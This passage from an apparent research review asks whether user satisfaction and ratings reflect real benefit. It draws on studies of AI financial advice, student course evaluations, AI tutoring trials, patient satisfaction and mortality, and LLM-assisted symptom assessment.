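| | Personalized assistant | Generic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, and the choice fits | 90 | 110 |
| Informed, but the choice does not fit | 20 | 40 |
| Not informed, but the choice fits | 70 | 30 |
| Not informed, and the choice does not fit | 20 | 20 |
| **Good decisions** | **45%** | **55%** |

The personalized assistant led more people to the job that suited their stated values (160 against 140), but it left fewer people informed (110 against 150). A win rate would not have separated these effects. The developer now has a specific fault to fix, and could have the assistant give the pay and hours before it recommends a job.

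One could object that the 70 uninformed pharmacists with suitable jobs have nothing to complain about. Some may have wanted a recommendation rather than a lesson, and Mulley and colleagues think that a patient who asks for a recommendation should get one. To avoid penalizing sensible delegation, the researcher could give these 70 the missing facts and see how many change their minds. If nearly all kept their choice, the assistant would have made a good preference diagnosis.

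### Financial advice and life-cycle theory

Economists sometimes judge a decision by a theory of what a sensible person would do, instead of by the person's stated values. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, do this using life-cycle theory, according to which people should save in good years to support themselves in bad ones and in retirement. In its standard form, a person chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

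u(c₁) + β × u(c₂) + β² × u(c₃) + …

Here c is spending in each year and u is the satisfaction it brings. Each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. The discount factor, β, is the weight of next year's satisfaction relative to this year's. It is usually a little below 1, because most people prefer to have good things sooner.

Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write messages to an AI model that described their finances and asked for advice on spending and investing. The researchers kept 952 sets of messages. They then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to a maximum of 90, with random pay changes, job losses and market returns. In each year of each life, the procedure was:

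1. The program picked messages from a respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaced the figures with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answered the messages.
3. A second model translated the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The simulated person followed the advice exactly and moved on to the next year.

The broad advice was good by the theory's standards. A third of the respondents owned no shares, but nearly everyone in the simulation came to own some, mostly through diversified funds. The simulated people also held a smaller proportion in shares after about age 45. More than 20% of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, whereas almost all the simulated people had more than that by age 30.

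The advice was worse in its details. The theory reproduces it only with a β of 1.034, which would make a pleasure at 65 count about three times as much as the same pleasure at 30. Retired people withdrew 4% of their savings or less in 98% of cases, although under the theory they should almost always withdraw more. When people lost their jobs, the model's advice was to cut spending by about half, in line with their income, even though they had savings for such a time. The advice also rarely included rebalancing, which means selling some shares after a rise to keep risk steady. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar advice.

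A more structured message brought β down to 0.99 and produced steadier spending, but did not increase rebalancing. The message contained the person's full finances, assumptions about returns and taxes, and an instruction to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning. When Choukhmane and colleagues added only the financial details to the respondents' own messages, the advice changed little. So most of the improvement came from the instructions and assumptions, not from knowing more about the user.

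The results show what would happen if people followed the advice for life, which few will do. They also depend on what the model is asked. When Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several models to recommend stocks in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, the portfolios were undiversified, and the stocks were chosen mainly by how much media attention the companies received.

### Whose standard of good advice

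An evaluator can apply life-cycle theory to advice before anyone acts on it and without asking users anything, which is an advantage over the pharmacists' questionnaire. But the theory includes assumptions about what users want. One 25-year-old respondent wrote that they wanted to go out more and struggled to justify spending. In the simulation, a 26-year-old sent this message, and the resulting advice amounted to saving 29% of take-home pay. Whether that is too much depends on how this person weighs fun now against security later, and an evaluator cannot learn that from the theory.

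The conflict is limited because Choukhmane and colleagues compare observed behaviour with the theory only on broad principles, such as holding diversified funds and building a reserve, that hold across a wide range of assumptions about patience and risk. An evaluator can apply these principles to most users without knowing their individual preferences. The right amount of risk depends more on the person, so to judge it the evaluator should put the user's own patience and tolerance for risk into the formula instead of a typical person's.

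The study's results on gender show why this matters for personalization. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" to otherwise identical messages lowered the recommended share of diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points in a single year's advice. Messages written by women lowered it by a further 0.96 points, whichever label they carried. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), the label's effect could be a reasonable guess about women's circumstances or a bias from the training data. Either way, the assistant could ask the user how much risk she wants.

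She is unlikely to notice the difference herself. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same message five times, the recommended share of stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 points, far more than the effect of the label.

Simulated wealth is also a poor substitute for either standard. Messages from people who had not used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less simulated wealth at age 60, almost entirely because the model's advice to them was to save less. The model's advice generally called for more saving than the theory supports, so these people may have received the better advice.

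### Values that form during the conversation

The pharmacists' questionnaire works only if they already have values to report. Many people facing an unfamiliar choice don't, and work out what they care about as they talk it over. In *The Association Between Patient-Reported Outcome Measurement Scores and Preference for Specific Interventions*, every patient named a preferred treatment after seeing the doctor, but the researchers could not tell whether these were the patients' own preferences or what they thought their doctor or family wanted to hear. An assistant that praises teaching could similarly lead a pharmacist to value varied work more, then score well for recommending a varied job.

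Recording values before the conversation would prevent this, but it would also hold people to views they formed before they knew the facts. It would be better to ask both before and after, and to compare the two randomly assigned groups. Suppose everyone learns about the £9,000 pay cut, but users of the personalized assistant end up caring much less about pay than users of the generic one. The facts alone cannot explain that gap, so it probably comes from how the assistant presented them. The comparison would reveal this influence but not which group's values are right. Later verdicts have the same problem when an assistant has changed what the user wants.

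### Different ways to calculate a match

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a choice matches the patient's values. Sepucha and colleagues found in their 2013 review that only 13 of 86 trials of decision aids had measured this, and that the methods varied widely. Some compared the treatment with the patient's stated preference, and others used statistical models. Several trials counted people as making an informed choice if they knew enough, felt clear about their values and could name a preference, without checking whether the choice fitted those values.

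*A targeted decision aid for the elderly* counted people as prepared to decide about bowel cancer screening if they answered at least 10 of 15 questions correctly and felt clear about their values. The share who met both conditions rose from 4% to 41% after people used the aid. This is evidence of learning and confidence, but someone could meet both conditions and still choose against those values.

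The pharmacist's result also depends on the formula. After she learns about the pay, the hospital job scores 120 on the weighted sum and the teaching job scores 119. If only her most important goal counts, teaching wins, because she cares most about variety. Teaching also wins if the researcher checks whether she got the job she says she prefers.

A one-point gap is too small to call her choice a mistake. The researcher should therefore choose the formula before seeing any results, count either option as a match when their scores are nearly tied, and report whether another reasonable formula would reverse the ranking of the two assistants. The researcher should also publish the knowledge scores separately, since they do not depend on the formula.

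### Good decisions with bad results

Luck affects how decisions turn out, as it does with advice. Sepucha and colleagues compare choosing a treatment to making a bet, which people should judge by the odds rather than the outcome. If a patient chose surgery and suffered a rare complication, the researchers would use the complication to improve the surgery but would not count it against the patient's decision. They also warn that, in hindsight, people may remember a decision as worse than it was if the result was bad.

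Judging the quality of users' decisions has an advantage over scoring an assistant by what happened to each user. But it would be hard to call an assistant successful if its users made excellent decisions and kept ending up poor or ill. If informed choices led to worse results than uninformed ones across thousands of users, the evaluator should suspect that the supposed facts behind those choices were wrong.

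Those facts come from measuring outcomes. Researchers know how many people have less pain after a knee replacement because they followed patients after surgery. Nobody has done that work for many new investments and diets, so an evaluator cannot write a good knowledge test about them. An evaluator who judges decisions does not have to wait for each user's result, but other people's results must already be known.

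### When there is nothing to decide

Much of what people do with assistants involves no choice between options. Sepucha and colleagues leave quitting smoking and losing weight out of their review because such changes often need other kinds of support. A smoker can make an informed decision to quit in an afternoon and then need months of help to stick to it. A questionnaire about the decision would measure almost none of what a good assistant does for him.

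Similarly, the university can ask whether its students made an informed choice between the two statistics tutors, but it could give them the information they needed only because it had tested what they had learned.

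## Whether satisfied students learn more

Unlike the invented university, real universities often hand out rating forms near the end of a course and use the average scores to decide whom to hire and promote. They assume that students who feel they are learning usually are, as does a developer that scores an AI tutor by its star ratings. If that is true, the invented statistics tutors are an unusual exception, and users' own ratings are good enough for education. Researchers have checked this assumption against exam results for decades, and have recently begun to do the same for AI.

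### Active classes and polished lectures

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching physics to 149 Harvard students. In the passive classes, an experienced lecturer explained the material and solved example problems while the students copied the answers onto a handout. In the active classes, students tried the same problems in small groups, then saw the same solutions.

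The researchers randomly split each course into two groups for two consecutive meetings. In the first, one group had an active class on static equilibrium while the other had a lecture on it. The groups then switched methods for the second meeting, on fluids. This design, called a crossover, compares each student's results under the two methods. An easier topic or a better instructor could not favour one method, because each topic and each instructor appeared once with each method.

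After each class, students rated their feeling of learning by saying how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. The researcher who wrote the tests had seen only a list of learning objectives, not the slides or handouts.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations (SD) higher on the test after active classes than after lectures, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 SD lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen lecture student would report a stronger feeling of learning than a randomly chosen active-class student about 65% of the time, but would do worse on the test about 63% of the time. A university that chose between the methods by their win rate on feeling of learning would therefore choose lectures.

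This is close to what happened with the invented tutors, but the evidence has limits. Students took the test right after a single class, so it doesn't show what they remembered in the exam. They were also new to classes this active, and might have liked them more with practice. The feeling of learning misled students about which method worked better, but it could still be useful for other purposes. It was more strongly correlated with test scores among students who already knew more physics.

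### Why easy study feels effective

Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook a smooth explanation for their own understanding. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 had found the active classes disjointed, and 16 had found the lectures easier to follow and more enjoyable. Students who thought an instructor taught effectively, by which they mostly meant clearly and smoothly, reported a feeling of learning half a standard deviation higher than the others. Once the researchers controlled for this, the type of class made no significant difference to the feeling of learning. In an earlier experiment they cite, which varied only the delivery, people who watched a fluent five-minute lecture expected to remember more than people who watched a halting one, but both groups recalled the same amount.

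Fluency explains why students overrate lectures, but not why they learned more from struggling. The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that make study slower and harder but help people remember and use the material later. Examples include spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problems, and trying to recall an answer before looking it up. Bjork distinguishes how easily something comes to mind now from how firmly a person has learned it. Rereading a page makes its contents come to mind easily, so the reader feels she knows them. Recalling a half-forgotten fact feels worse but strengthens memory more than rereading does.

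In 2006, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students study short passages. Students who kept rereading a passage expected to remember it better than those who practised recalling it. They did remember more five minutes later, but less after a week. An evaluator who tested the students only at five minutes would have wrongly expected the rereaders to remember more a week later too.

A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it with effort, so a problem far beyond a student's ability or a badly printed handout is no help. Suppose the personalized statistics tutor reads in its notes that a student dislikes being stuck, and shows her the next step early. This takes away the most useful part of the exercise if she would have worked it out in another two minutes, but saves her a wasted evening if she lacks the algebra to start. The tutor can't tell which is the case from the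 note about her dislike. It could tell from a record of the problems she has solved without help, and could use that record to keep the work hard enough.

Students can also learn to interpret the struggle differently. Near the start of another course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining active learning and presenting the results of the Harvard experiment. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved. The course had no comparison group, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway. Still, a tutor could easily give the same explanation before it withholds an answer.

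### Course ratings and exam results

Two physics classes are a small sample. To test ratings of whole courses, researchers mostly use multisection studies. A large course such as introductory psychology often has many sections, each with its own instructor but all with the same final exam. Researchers correlate each section's average rating with its average exam score. A positive correlation means sections with higher-rated instructors tend to do better on the exam.

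In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 multisection studies and found an average correlation of .43 between instructor ratings and student achievement. He concluded that students do "a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers" by how much they have learned. Reviewers and handbooks for new lecturers repeated the finding for decades.

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, went back to the original studies and found that many were tiny. More than a third of the studies Cohen used had ten or fewer sections, and he weighted them all equally. With only five sections, chance can produce almost any correlation. The five-section studies that Uttl and colleagues collected found correlations from −.80 to .92. The three largest studies, with 85 to 190 sections, found correlations between −.26 and .04.

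If journals published every study, these chance errors would largely cancel out. But journals prefer statistically significant results, and a study of five sections reaches significance only if its correlation is above about .88. Suppose ratings and learning are unrelated, and 200 researchers each study five sections. About five of them will find a significant positive correlation by chance. If only those five publish, readers will see a nearly perfect relationship where none exists. A study of 100 sections needs a correlation of only about .20, so a chance finding exaggerates the relationship much less.

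Uttl and colleagues corrected for this in several ways. One was to estimate how the correlations change as studies get bigger, then extend the trend to a hypothetical study of unlimited size. They applied this method to Cohen's data and to a new collection of 97 studies. The last column below expresses each correlation as the chance that the higher-rated of two instructors also has the section with the higher exam average, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

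| Estimate | Correlation | Higher-rated instructor has the better section |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's average from 1981 | .43 | 64% |
| Cohen's data, corrected for small studies | .27 | 59% |
| 97 studies, not corrected | .23 | 57% |
| 97 studies, corrected | .12 | 54% |
| The 34 studies that allow for students' prior ability, corrected | −.06 | 48% |

The last row is the most informative, because students in nearly all these studies chose their own sections. If well-prepared students seek out popular instructors, those sections will do better on the exam even if the instructors teach no better than others. Controlling for students' prior knowledge removes much of this effect. The remaining correlation plausibly lies between −.17 and .07, a range that includes zero and falls well below Cohen's figure.

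The correction could be too large if ratings reflect learning better in the kinds of course that small studies examined. But the largest tenth of the 97 studies need no such correction, and their average correlation between ratings and learning is only .08.

Some researchers also stood to gain from a high correlation between ratings and learning. *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, a follow-up to the 2017 analysis, reports that several early researchers had developed rating forms or worked for organizations that sold them. One, Peter Frey, founded a company to sell his form. Five of his six studies had nine or fewer course sections and reported correlations between .60 and .91. Studies that small produce extreme results by chance, so this doesn't show that he did anything improper, but he had more reason than most to publish the favourable ones.

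### Teaching that shows in later courses

A final exam can also mislead, as it did when the invented tutor drilled students on old exam papers. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, could check this at the United States Air Force Academy because it randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses and makes everyone take the courses that follow. Random assignment means that popular professors do not attract better students. Even a humanities major with a bad calculus teacher must still take Calculus II and six engineering courses.

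Their data cover 10,534 students between 2000 and 2007. In introductory calculus, all sections had the same syllabus and exams, and professors split the grading by question, each marking the same question for every student. A lenient professor could therefore do little to raise his own students' marks. Carrell and West estimated how much each introductory calculus professor added to students' scores in that course and in the later courses that build on it.

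Professors whose students did best in introductory calculus tended to have students who did worse in later courses. Student ratings were positively correlated with scores in the introductory course and negatively correlated with later achievement. The professor who ranked last for later achievement ranked sixth for student ratings and seventh for introductory scores. Students of less experienced instructors without doctorates did better in the introductory course, while students of senior professors did better in later courses.

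Carrell and West suggest that some professors taught to the exam, which all of them saw in advance. Alternatively, students who found the first course hard may have developed better study habits. In either case, professors whose students were less prepared for later courses received higher ratings.

The reversal may be specific to mathematics. In an earlier version of the paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West found that ratings predicted achievement in the current course but predicted later achievement poorly, which is weaker than a negative relationship. The calculus results are still a reason to be cautious about preferring outcome measures to ratings. The university in the example tested its statistics students at the end of the month, and a tutor could have raised those marks in ways that left students less prepared for the next course. A more reliable test would follow both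 groups into that course.

### What student ratings can measure

Defenders of ratings can point to the Air Force data. Students' ratings rose with their exam scores, so the students had noticed something real about their professors. They could not have known how they would do in engineering two years later, and it seems unfair to dismiss their judgement for failing to predict that.

Students also see far more of a course than an exam can test or a visiting inspector can watch. They know whether the instructor explains things clearly, answers questions, marks fairly and turns up on time. Ratings cost little to collect, and they give students a say in how their university treats them. Uttl and colleagues want universities to stop using ratings to measure teaching effectiveness, but they say that using them as feedback for instructors is uncontroversial.

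Multisection studies may also be an unusually hard test of students' judgment. Every instructor follows one syllabus and prepares students for one exam, so there may be few real differences between sections for students to detect. Students might do better at comparing courses that differ more. The Harvard experiment counts against this, though, because its two kinds of class were very different and students still thought the less effective one had taught them more.

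The best argument for ratings is that enjoyment can affect later learning. A student who hates her statistics course may drop it and learn no more statistics, however good the teaching was. Carrell and West cite a study by Hoffmann and Oreopoulos, which found that an instructor's ratings affect whether students drop a course and whether they take others in the subject. So the fun personalized tutor might do more good over three years than the generic one, even though its students were six points behind after a month. The university could test this by counting how many students from each group take another statistics course and comparing how well they do in it.

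These arguments support asking students about things they can observe and paying attention when they are unhappy, but not using their answers to decide which of two teachers or tutors teaches more.

### Practising with AI and then losing it

A student who uses an AI tutor has another source of false confidence, because some of the work she hands in may not be hers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial ran for four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms.

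One group of pupils practised with only their textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a university business magazine, GPT Tutor drew on input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. All three groups then took an exam on the same material without AI. The results below compare each AI group with the first group.

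| | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice scores, with AI | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam scores, without AI | 17% lower | About the same |
| Pupils' own beliefs | Did not think they had done worse | Thought they had done better in the exam |

These percentages are relative to the textbook group's scores. If that group had averaged 30 points out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, GPT Base pupils would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. GPT Tutor pupils would have averaged 68 in practice and about 30 in the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". They got the practice problems right without learning how to solve them.

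Practice scores, though more objective than ratings, were just as misleading here because they measured what pupils could do with help. Pupils with GPT Base did not notice their loss, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had made a gain that did not appear in their exam results. A survey would therefore have wrongly favoured GPT Tutor over books.

The trial compared two kinds of AI help, neither of them personalized to the individual pupil. Teachers supplied GPT Tutor's safeguards, which were the same for everyone and removed most of the harm. This suggests that a tutor's rules about giving away answers can matter a great deal even without personalization.

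### A trial at 19 universities

AI can also improve students' results in an exam they take without it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (November 2026), Li, Bray and colleagues invited instructors of statistics, data analysis and similar subjects to design AI tools for their own courses. Some built tutors that asked questions before giving answers, and others built business simulations or unlimited practice exams. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would use the tools straight away and which would wait at least a term. The trial involved 7,200 students over three semesters.

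The study estimated the effect of the AI tools by comparing each class with earlier years of the same course under the same instructor. Suppose a class with the tools averages 74 in the exam, up from 70 in earlier years, while a class without them goes from 71 to 72. The first class improved by four points and the second by one, so the estimated effect is three points, or 0.25 SD if the standard deviation is 12 points. Subtracting the second class's improvement removes changes that affected both classes, such as students' growing use of ChatGPT at home.

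Li, Bray and colleagues measured learning only by supervised, in-person exams in which students could not use AI. They measured satisfaction by the universities' usual course evaluations, and engagement by records such as attendance, completed homework and logins. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly which effect sizes are compatible with the data.

| Effect of the AI tools, in SD | Counting each student | Counting each class |
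|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.32 (0.06 to 0.59) | 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) |
| Satisfaction | −0.11 (−0.31 to 0.10) | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.10) |
| Engagement | −0.07 (−0.35 to 0.20) | −0.05 (−0.27 to 0.16) |

A dean who looked only at course evaluations and attendance would have seen no reason to keep the tools. At Harvard the students' opinions contradicted the results, whereas here they did not reflect the improvement at all.

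The intervals are wide, however. The true effect on learning could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The top of either range would be more than five times 0.10 SD, the median effect the researchers cite from trials in schools. Satisfaction could have fallen by 0.31 SD or risen by 0.10. Learning and satisfaction could even have both risen by a small, similar amount, although the estimates make that unlikely. The researchers also decided to leave out ten classes whose exams did not reliably prevent AI use, but only after the trial had begun. This was sensible, since AI could have inflated those scores, but it gave them some influence over the result.

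When students in the classes that used the AI tools were asked about them directly in a separate survey, about 16 times as many said the tools had improved their experience as said the tools had made it worse. Only 2,019 of the 4,898 students replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. But a student can also like a tool and still give the course the same rating as before, because the rating depends on the lecturer, the workload and the grade she expects. A developer could therefore have concluded from the survey that students loved the tools, or from the course evaluations that the tools made no difference.

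In the same survey, students who thought the tools had helped were also more likely to say they had learned a lot, averaging 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for those who thought the tools had made things worse. Both ratings are students' opinions, and a student who enjoys a course may rate everything about it highly, so the gap is not evidence that the first group learned more.

The trial is good evidence that AI help can raise learning, but it did not test personalization. Instructors tailored the tools to their courses and to what they knew about their classes as a whole. Some of the coaching programs responded to each student's questions, but the trial did not compare them with versions that lacked information about the student. It also could not separate the effects of different tools, so it is unclear whether the tutors, the simulations or the practice exams helped most.

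### AI feedback that students like more

Even when a new tool does no harm, students can like it more without learning more from it. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 197 American students online for a one-hour lesson on how to combine words and pictures in teaching materials. The students took the same test before and after working through 13 exercises with feedback. One group got comments that experienced teachers had written in advance, with a link to the lecture slides. The other got comments that GPT-5 wrote about each student's answers, along with the most relevant slide and an optional spoken explanation.

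Both groups improved, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Students who got the AI feedback were more satisfied with it (4.46 out of 5 against 4.19) and found it clearer and more motivating. They also reported less mental effort (6.17 out of 10 against 7.22).

A win rate would have suggested that the AI feedback was the better way to learn, but the test scores do not support that. The AI feedback may still be the better product, because if two kinds of feedback teach equally well, a developer should choose the one that students find easier and more pleasant.

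The paper's title calls the learning "equivalent", but its data don't establish that. The study did not find a difference among 197 people, but either side could still have a modest advantage. The second test also came at the end of the same session. Bjork's work gives a reason to worry about the lower effort, since study that feels easier can leave weaker memories. But effort spent searching through a slide deck probably teaches nothing. A test a week later would help to show which kind of effort the AI had removed.

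This experiment is closer to personalization than the university trial because the AI responded to what each student had written. However, it had no other information about the student, and any competent tutor responds to a student's answers. The AI group also got slides chosen for them and a spoken explanation, so the study cannot show how much of their satisfaction came from the tailored comments.

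### Instructors made to resemble the learner

Mohammed, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *The Personalization Paradox*, did change the instructor to suit the individual. They presented the work at CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers. Each of their 25 participants sat at a table facing a transparent screen, where a life-sized virtual instructor told them where to place magnetic blocks on a grid. Participants worked with four versions of the instructor, in random order:

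- One had the participant's gender, a copy of their voice, and a manner of speaking based on their answers to a personality questionnaire.
- One had the participant's gender and voice.
- One had only the participant's gender.
- One had the opposite gender, and the voice and personality of a real instructor from the laboratory.

Participants rated their overall experience higher with the fully matched instructor than with the gender-matched or unmatched one. When they ranked all four instructors, they placed the unmatched one significantly lower than each of the others. Mohammed and colleagues write that participants "overwhelmingly preferred" the full match, but the difference in ranking between the full match and the two partial ones was not significant. The copied voice put some participants off, including one who found it "a bit creepy".

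The full match did not make people significantly faster. The only clear difference was that participants took longer with the unmatched instructor than with the gender-matched one. The researchers suggest that the fully matched instructor talked too much. When a participant put a block in the wrong place, the unmatched instructor named the right square and moved on, while an instructor that copied one participant's agreeable personality hesitated, reassured and joked before giving the correction.

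This is the only AI study here that varied the information the system had about the user, so it is the only one that tested personalization. It shows that people can prefer an instructor made to resemble them without finishing the task sooner. It can't show whether they learn more, because people can follow instructions to build something without learning how to build it, and nobody asked the participants to repeat the task alone.

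The unmatched instructor is also a poor substitute for a generic one, which would be the same for everyone. The researchers used what they knew about each participant to give the unmatched instructor the opposite gender, so its low ranking may reflect dislike of a deliberate mismatch more than any benefit from a match. Repeating the study with a generic instructor and asking participants to build the figure from memory a week later could show whether the resemblance helps people learn.

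## Whether satisfied patients and users of AI advice fare better

American health plans survey patients much as universities survey students, and some use the scores to set doctors' pay. Patients can judge parts of their care better than students can judge a lecture, because they know whether their pain has gone. They are less likely to know whether they needed an operation, and they cannot know how they would have done with another doctor. Researchers have therefore compared patients' ratings with their later health, and have recently begun similar tests on people who take advice from AI models.

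### Satisfied patients and death rates

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) analysed a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had recently seen a doctor. Respondents said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, then rated all their care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the five answers into one satisfaction score. The table compares the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied, adjusted for differences such as age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of health care.

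| Outcome | Most satisfied compared with least satisfied | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency visit in the next year | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital stay in the next year | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total spending in the next year | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
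| Death rate over about four years | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

Fenton and colleagues suggest that some doctors please patients by giving them what they ask for. Patients often request tests and drugs that will do them little good. Doctors often agree, and the patients are then more satisfied, but unnecessary treatment carries risks.

The most satisfied patients reported better health than the others, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that very ill people depend on their doctors, rate them warmly and die sooner. The gap in death rates also grew from 26% to 44% when the researchers left out people who had both poor health and at least three chronic diseases.

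Several of the same researchers later repeated the analysis with a larger sample of 92,952 respondents from 16 years of the survey, counting deaths within two years (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019, *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*). When they adjusted only for age, sex, income and similar characteristics, satisfaction was not clearly linked to the odds of dying. When they also adjusted for self-rated health, the odds were 57% higher in the most satisfied quarter than in the least satisfied. Further adjusting for smoking, chronic diseases and use of health care barely changed that figure. The link appeared only in women.

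A result that depends on self-rated health may come from the way people answer surveys. Suppose two women have equally weak hearts. One rates generously, calling her doctor excellent and her own health very good, while the other calls both mediocre. Adjusting for self-rated health compares the generous woman with people whose health really is very good, and she is more likely to die than they are. Satisfaction would then appear to be linked to higher mortality even if no doctor had harmed anyone. Another analysis of the survey, *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, found that people who reported better physical and mental health were also more satisfied, which fits this explanation.

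Unnecessary treatment could still contribute to deaths among satisfied patients. Healthy people are more satisfied and less likely to die, so failing to adjust for health could hide real harm from overtreatment. Jerant and colleagues conclude only that something about the women most satisfied with their doctors may raise their risk of death. The two studies are weak evidence that pleasing patients makes them more likely to die, but they provide no evidence that satisfied patients live longer.

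### Reviews that favour patient experience

Most other research is more favorable to patients' ratings. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) summarized 55 studies and found that better experiences generally went with safer and more effective care. Patients who reported good experiences also tended to be healthier, on both self-reported and objective measures, and to take medicine as prescribed and go for screening.

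Some findings about hospitals are the opposite of Fenton and colleagues' results. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites research in which patients satisfied with their hospital stay and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, spent $2,698 less per major operation at hospitals with higher ratings. The results may differ because a well-run hospital can both please its patients and avoid complications, whereas a comparison of individual patients also reflects differences in their health and temperament.

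A newer review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious about safety. It found 30 studies of hospital care, none of them a randomized trial. Seven reported that better experience consistently went with better safety, six found no link, and 17 had mixed results. None found that patients were safer where their experience was worse. King and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. They work for a charity that sells patient surveys, so they have a reason to want the surveys to matter.

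Even a strong link between ratings and outcomes would not show which came first. A patient who falls out of bed and breaks a hip will probably rate the ward badly because of the injury. Ratings can therefore help detect harm that patients notice, but raising them would not necessarily make patients safer.

### Questions that patients can answer

King and colleagues suspect that specific questions are more informative than a single overall score, which may depend on expectations and general impressions. In one study they reviewed, safety records were related to whether patients said that they always got help and that staff controlled their pain, but not to what patients said about explanations of medicines and discharge information.

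The counts in the review give this idea only modest support. All six studies that found no link measured only overall satisfaction, but so did five of the seven that found a consistent link. A better reason to prefer specific questions is that patients are often the best witnesses to what happened. A woman recovering from surgery knows whether a nurse came when she rang and whether she understood what the surgeon told her. If she is asked to score her care out of ten, she may have to guess whether the surgeon's assessment was correct.

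Developers could write questions about AI advice in the same way. After a conversation about a rash, a developer might ask the user whether the assistant asked how long the rash had lasted and which medicines she took, and whether it told her when to see a doctor. She can answer without medical training, and the developer can check her answers against the transcript. Doctors would still have to decide which questions a good assistant should ask.

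### Assessing symptoms with an AI model

An assistant can also give sound medical information without helping the person who asked for it. In an Oxford-led study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK up to two written cases each. Participants imagined having the symptoms described, then chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten cases, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

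The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the full cases directly to the three models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
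| Model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Whichever model they used, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. A comparison group with no assigned model chose the right action about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users. For example, if a third of the AI users had named one, about 47% of the comparison group would have.

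Participants lost the benefit of the models' knowledge in two stages. First, some of it never entered the conversation, because participants left out details or the model misread what they wrote. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often did not include it in their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were right, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

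The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

None of this showed up in the usual tests. The models did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. These named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had trouble with different cases. Personalization benchmarks such as PrefDisco and LifeSim also rely on simulated users, so their results may not match those of real users either.

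The study took place in 2024, and current models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but thought it unclear whether their users would too. A model that asks good questions and ends with one clear recommendation could remove much of the loss, but only another trial with real people would show whether today's models achieve this. The participants also read about symptoms rather than feeling them, and someone with a terrible headache might describe it more carefully than they did, or less.

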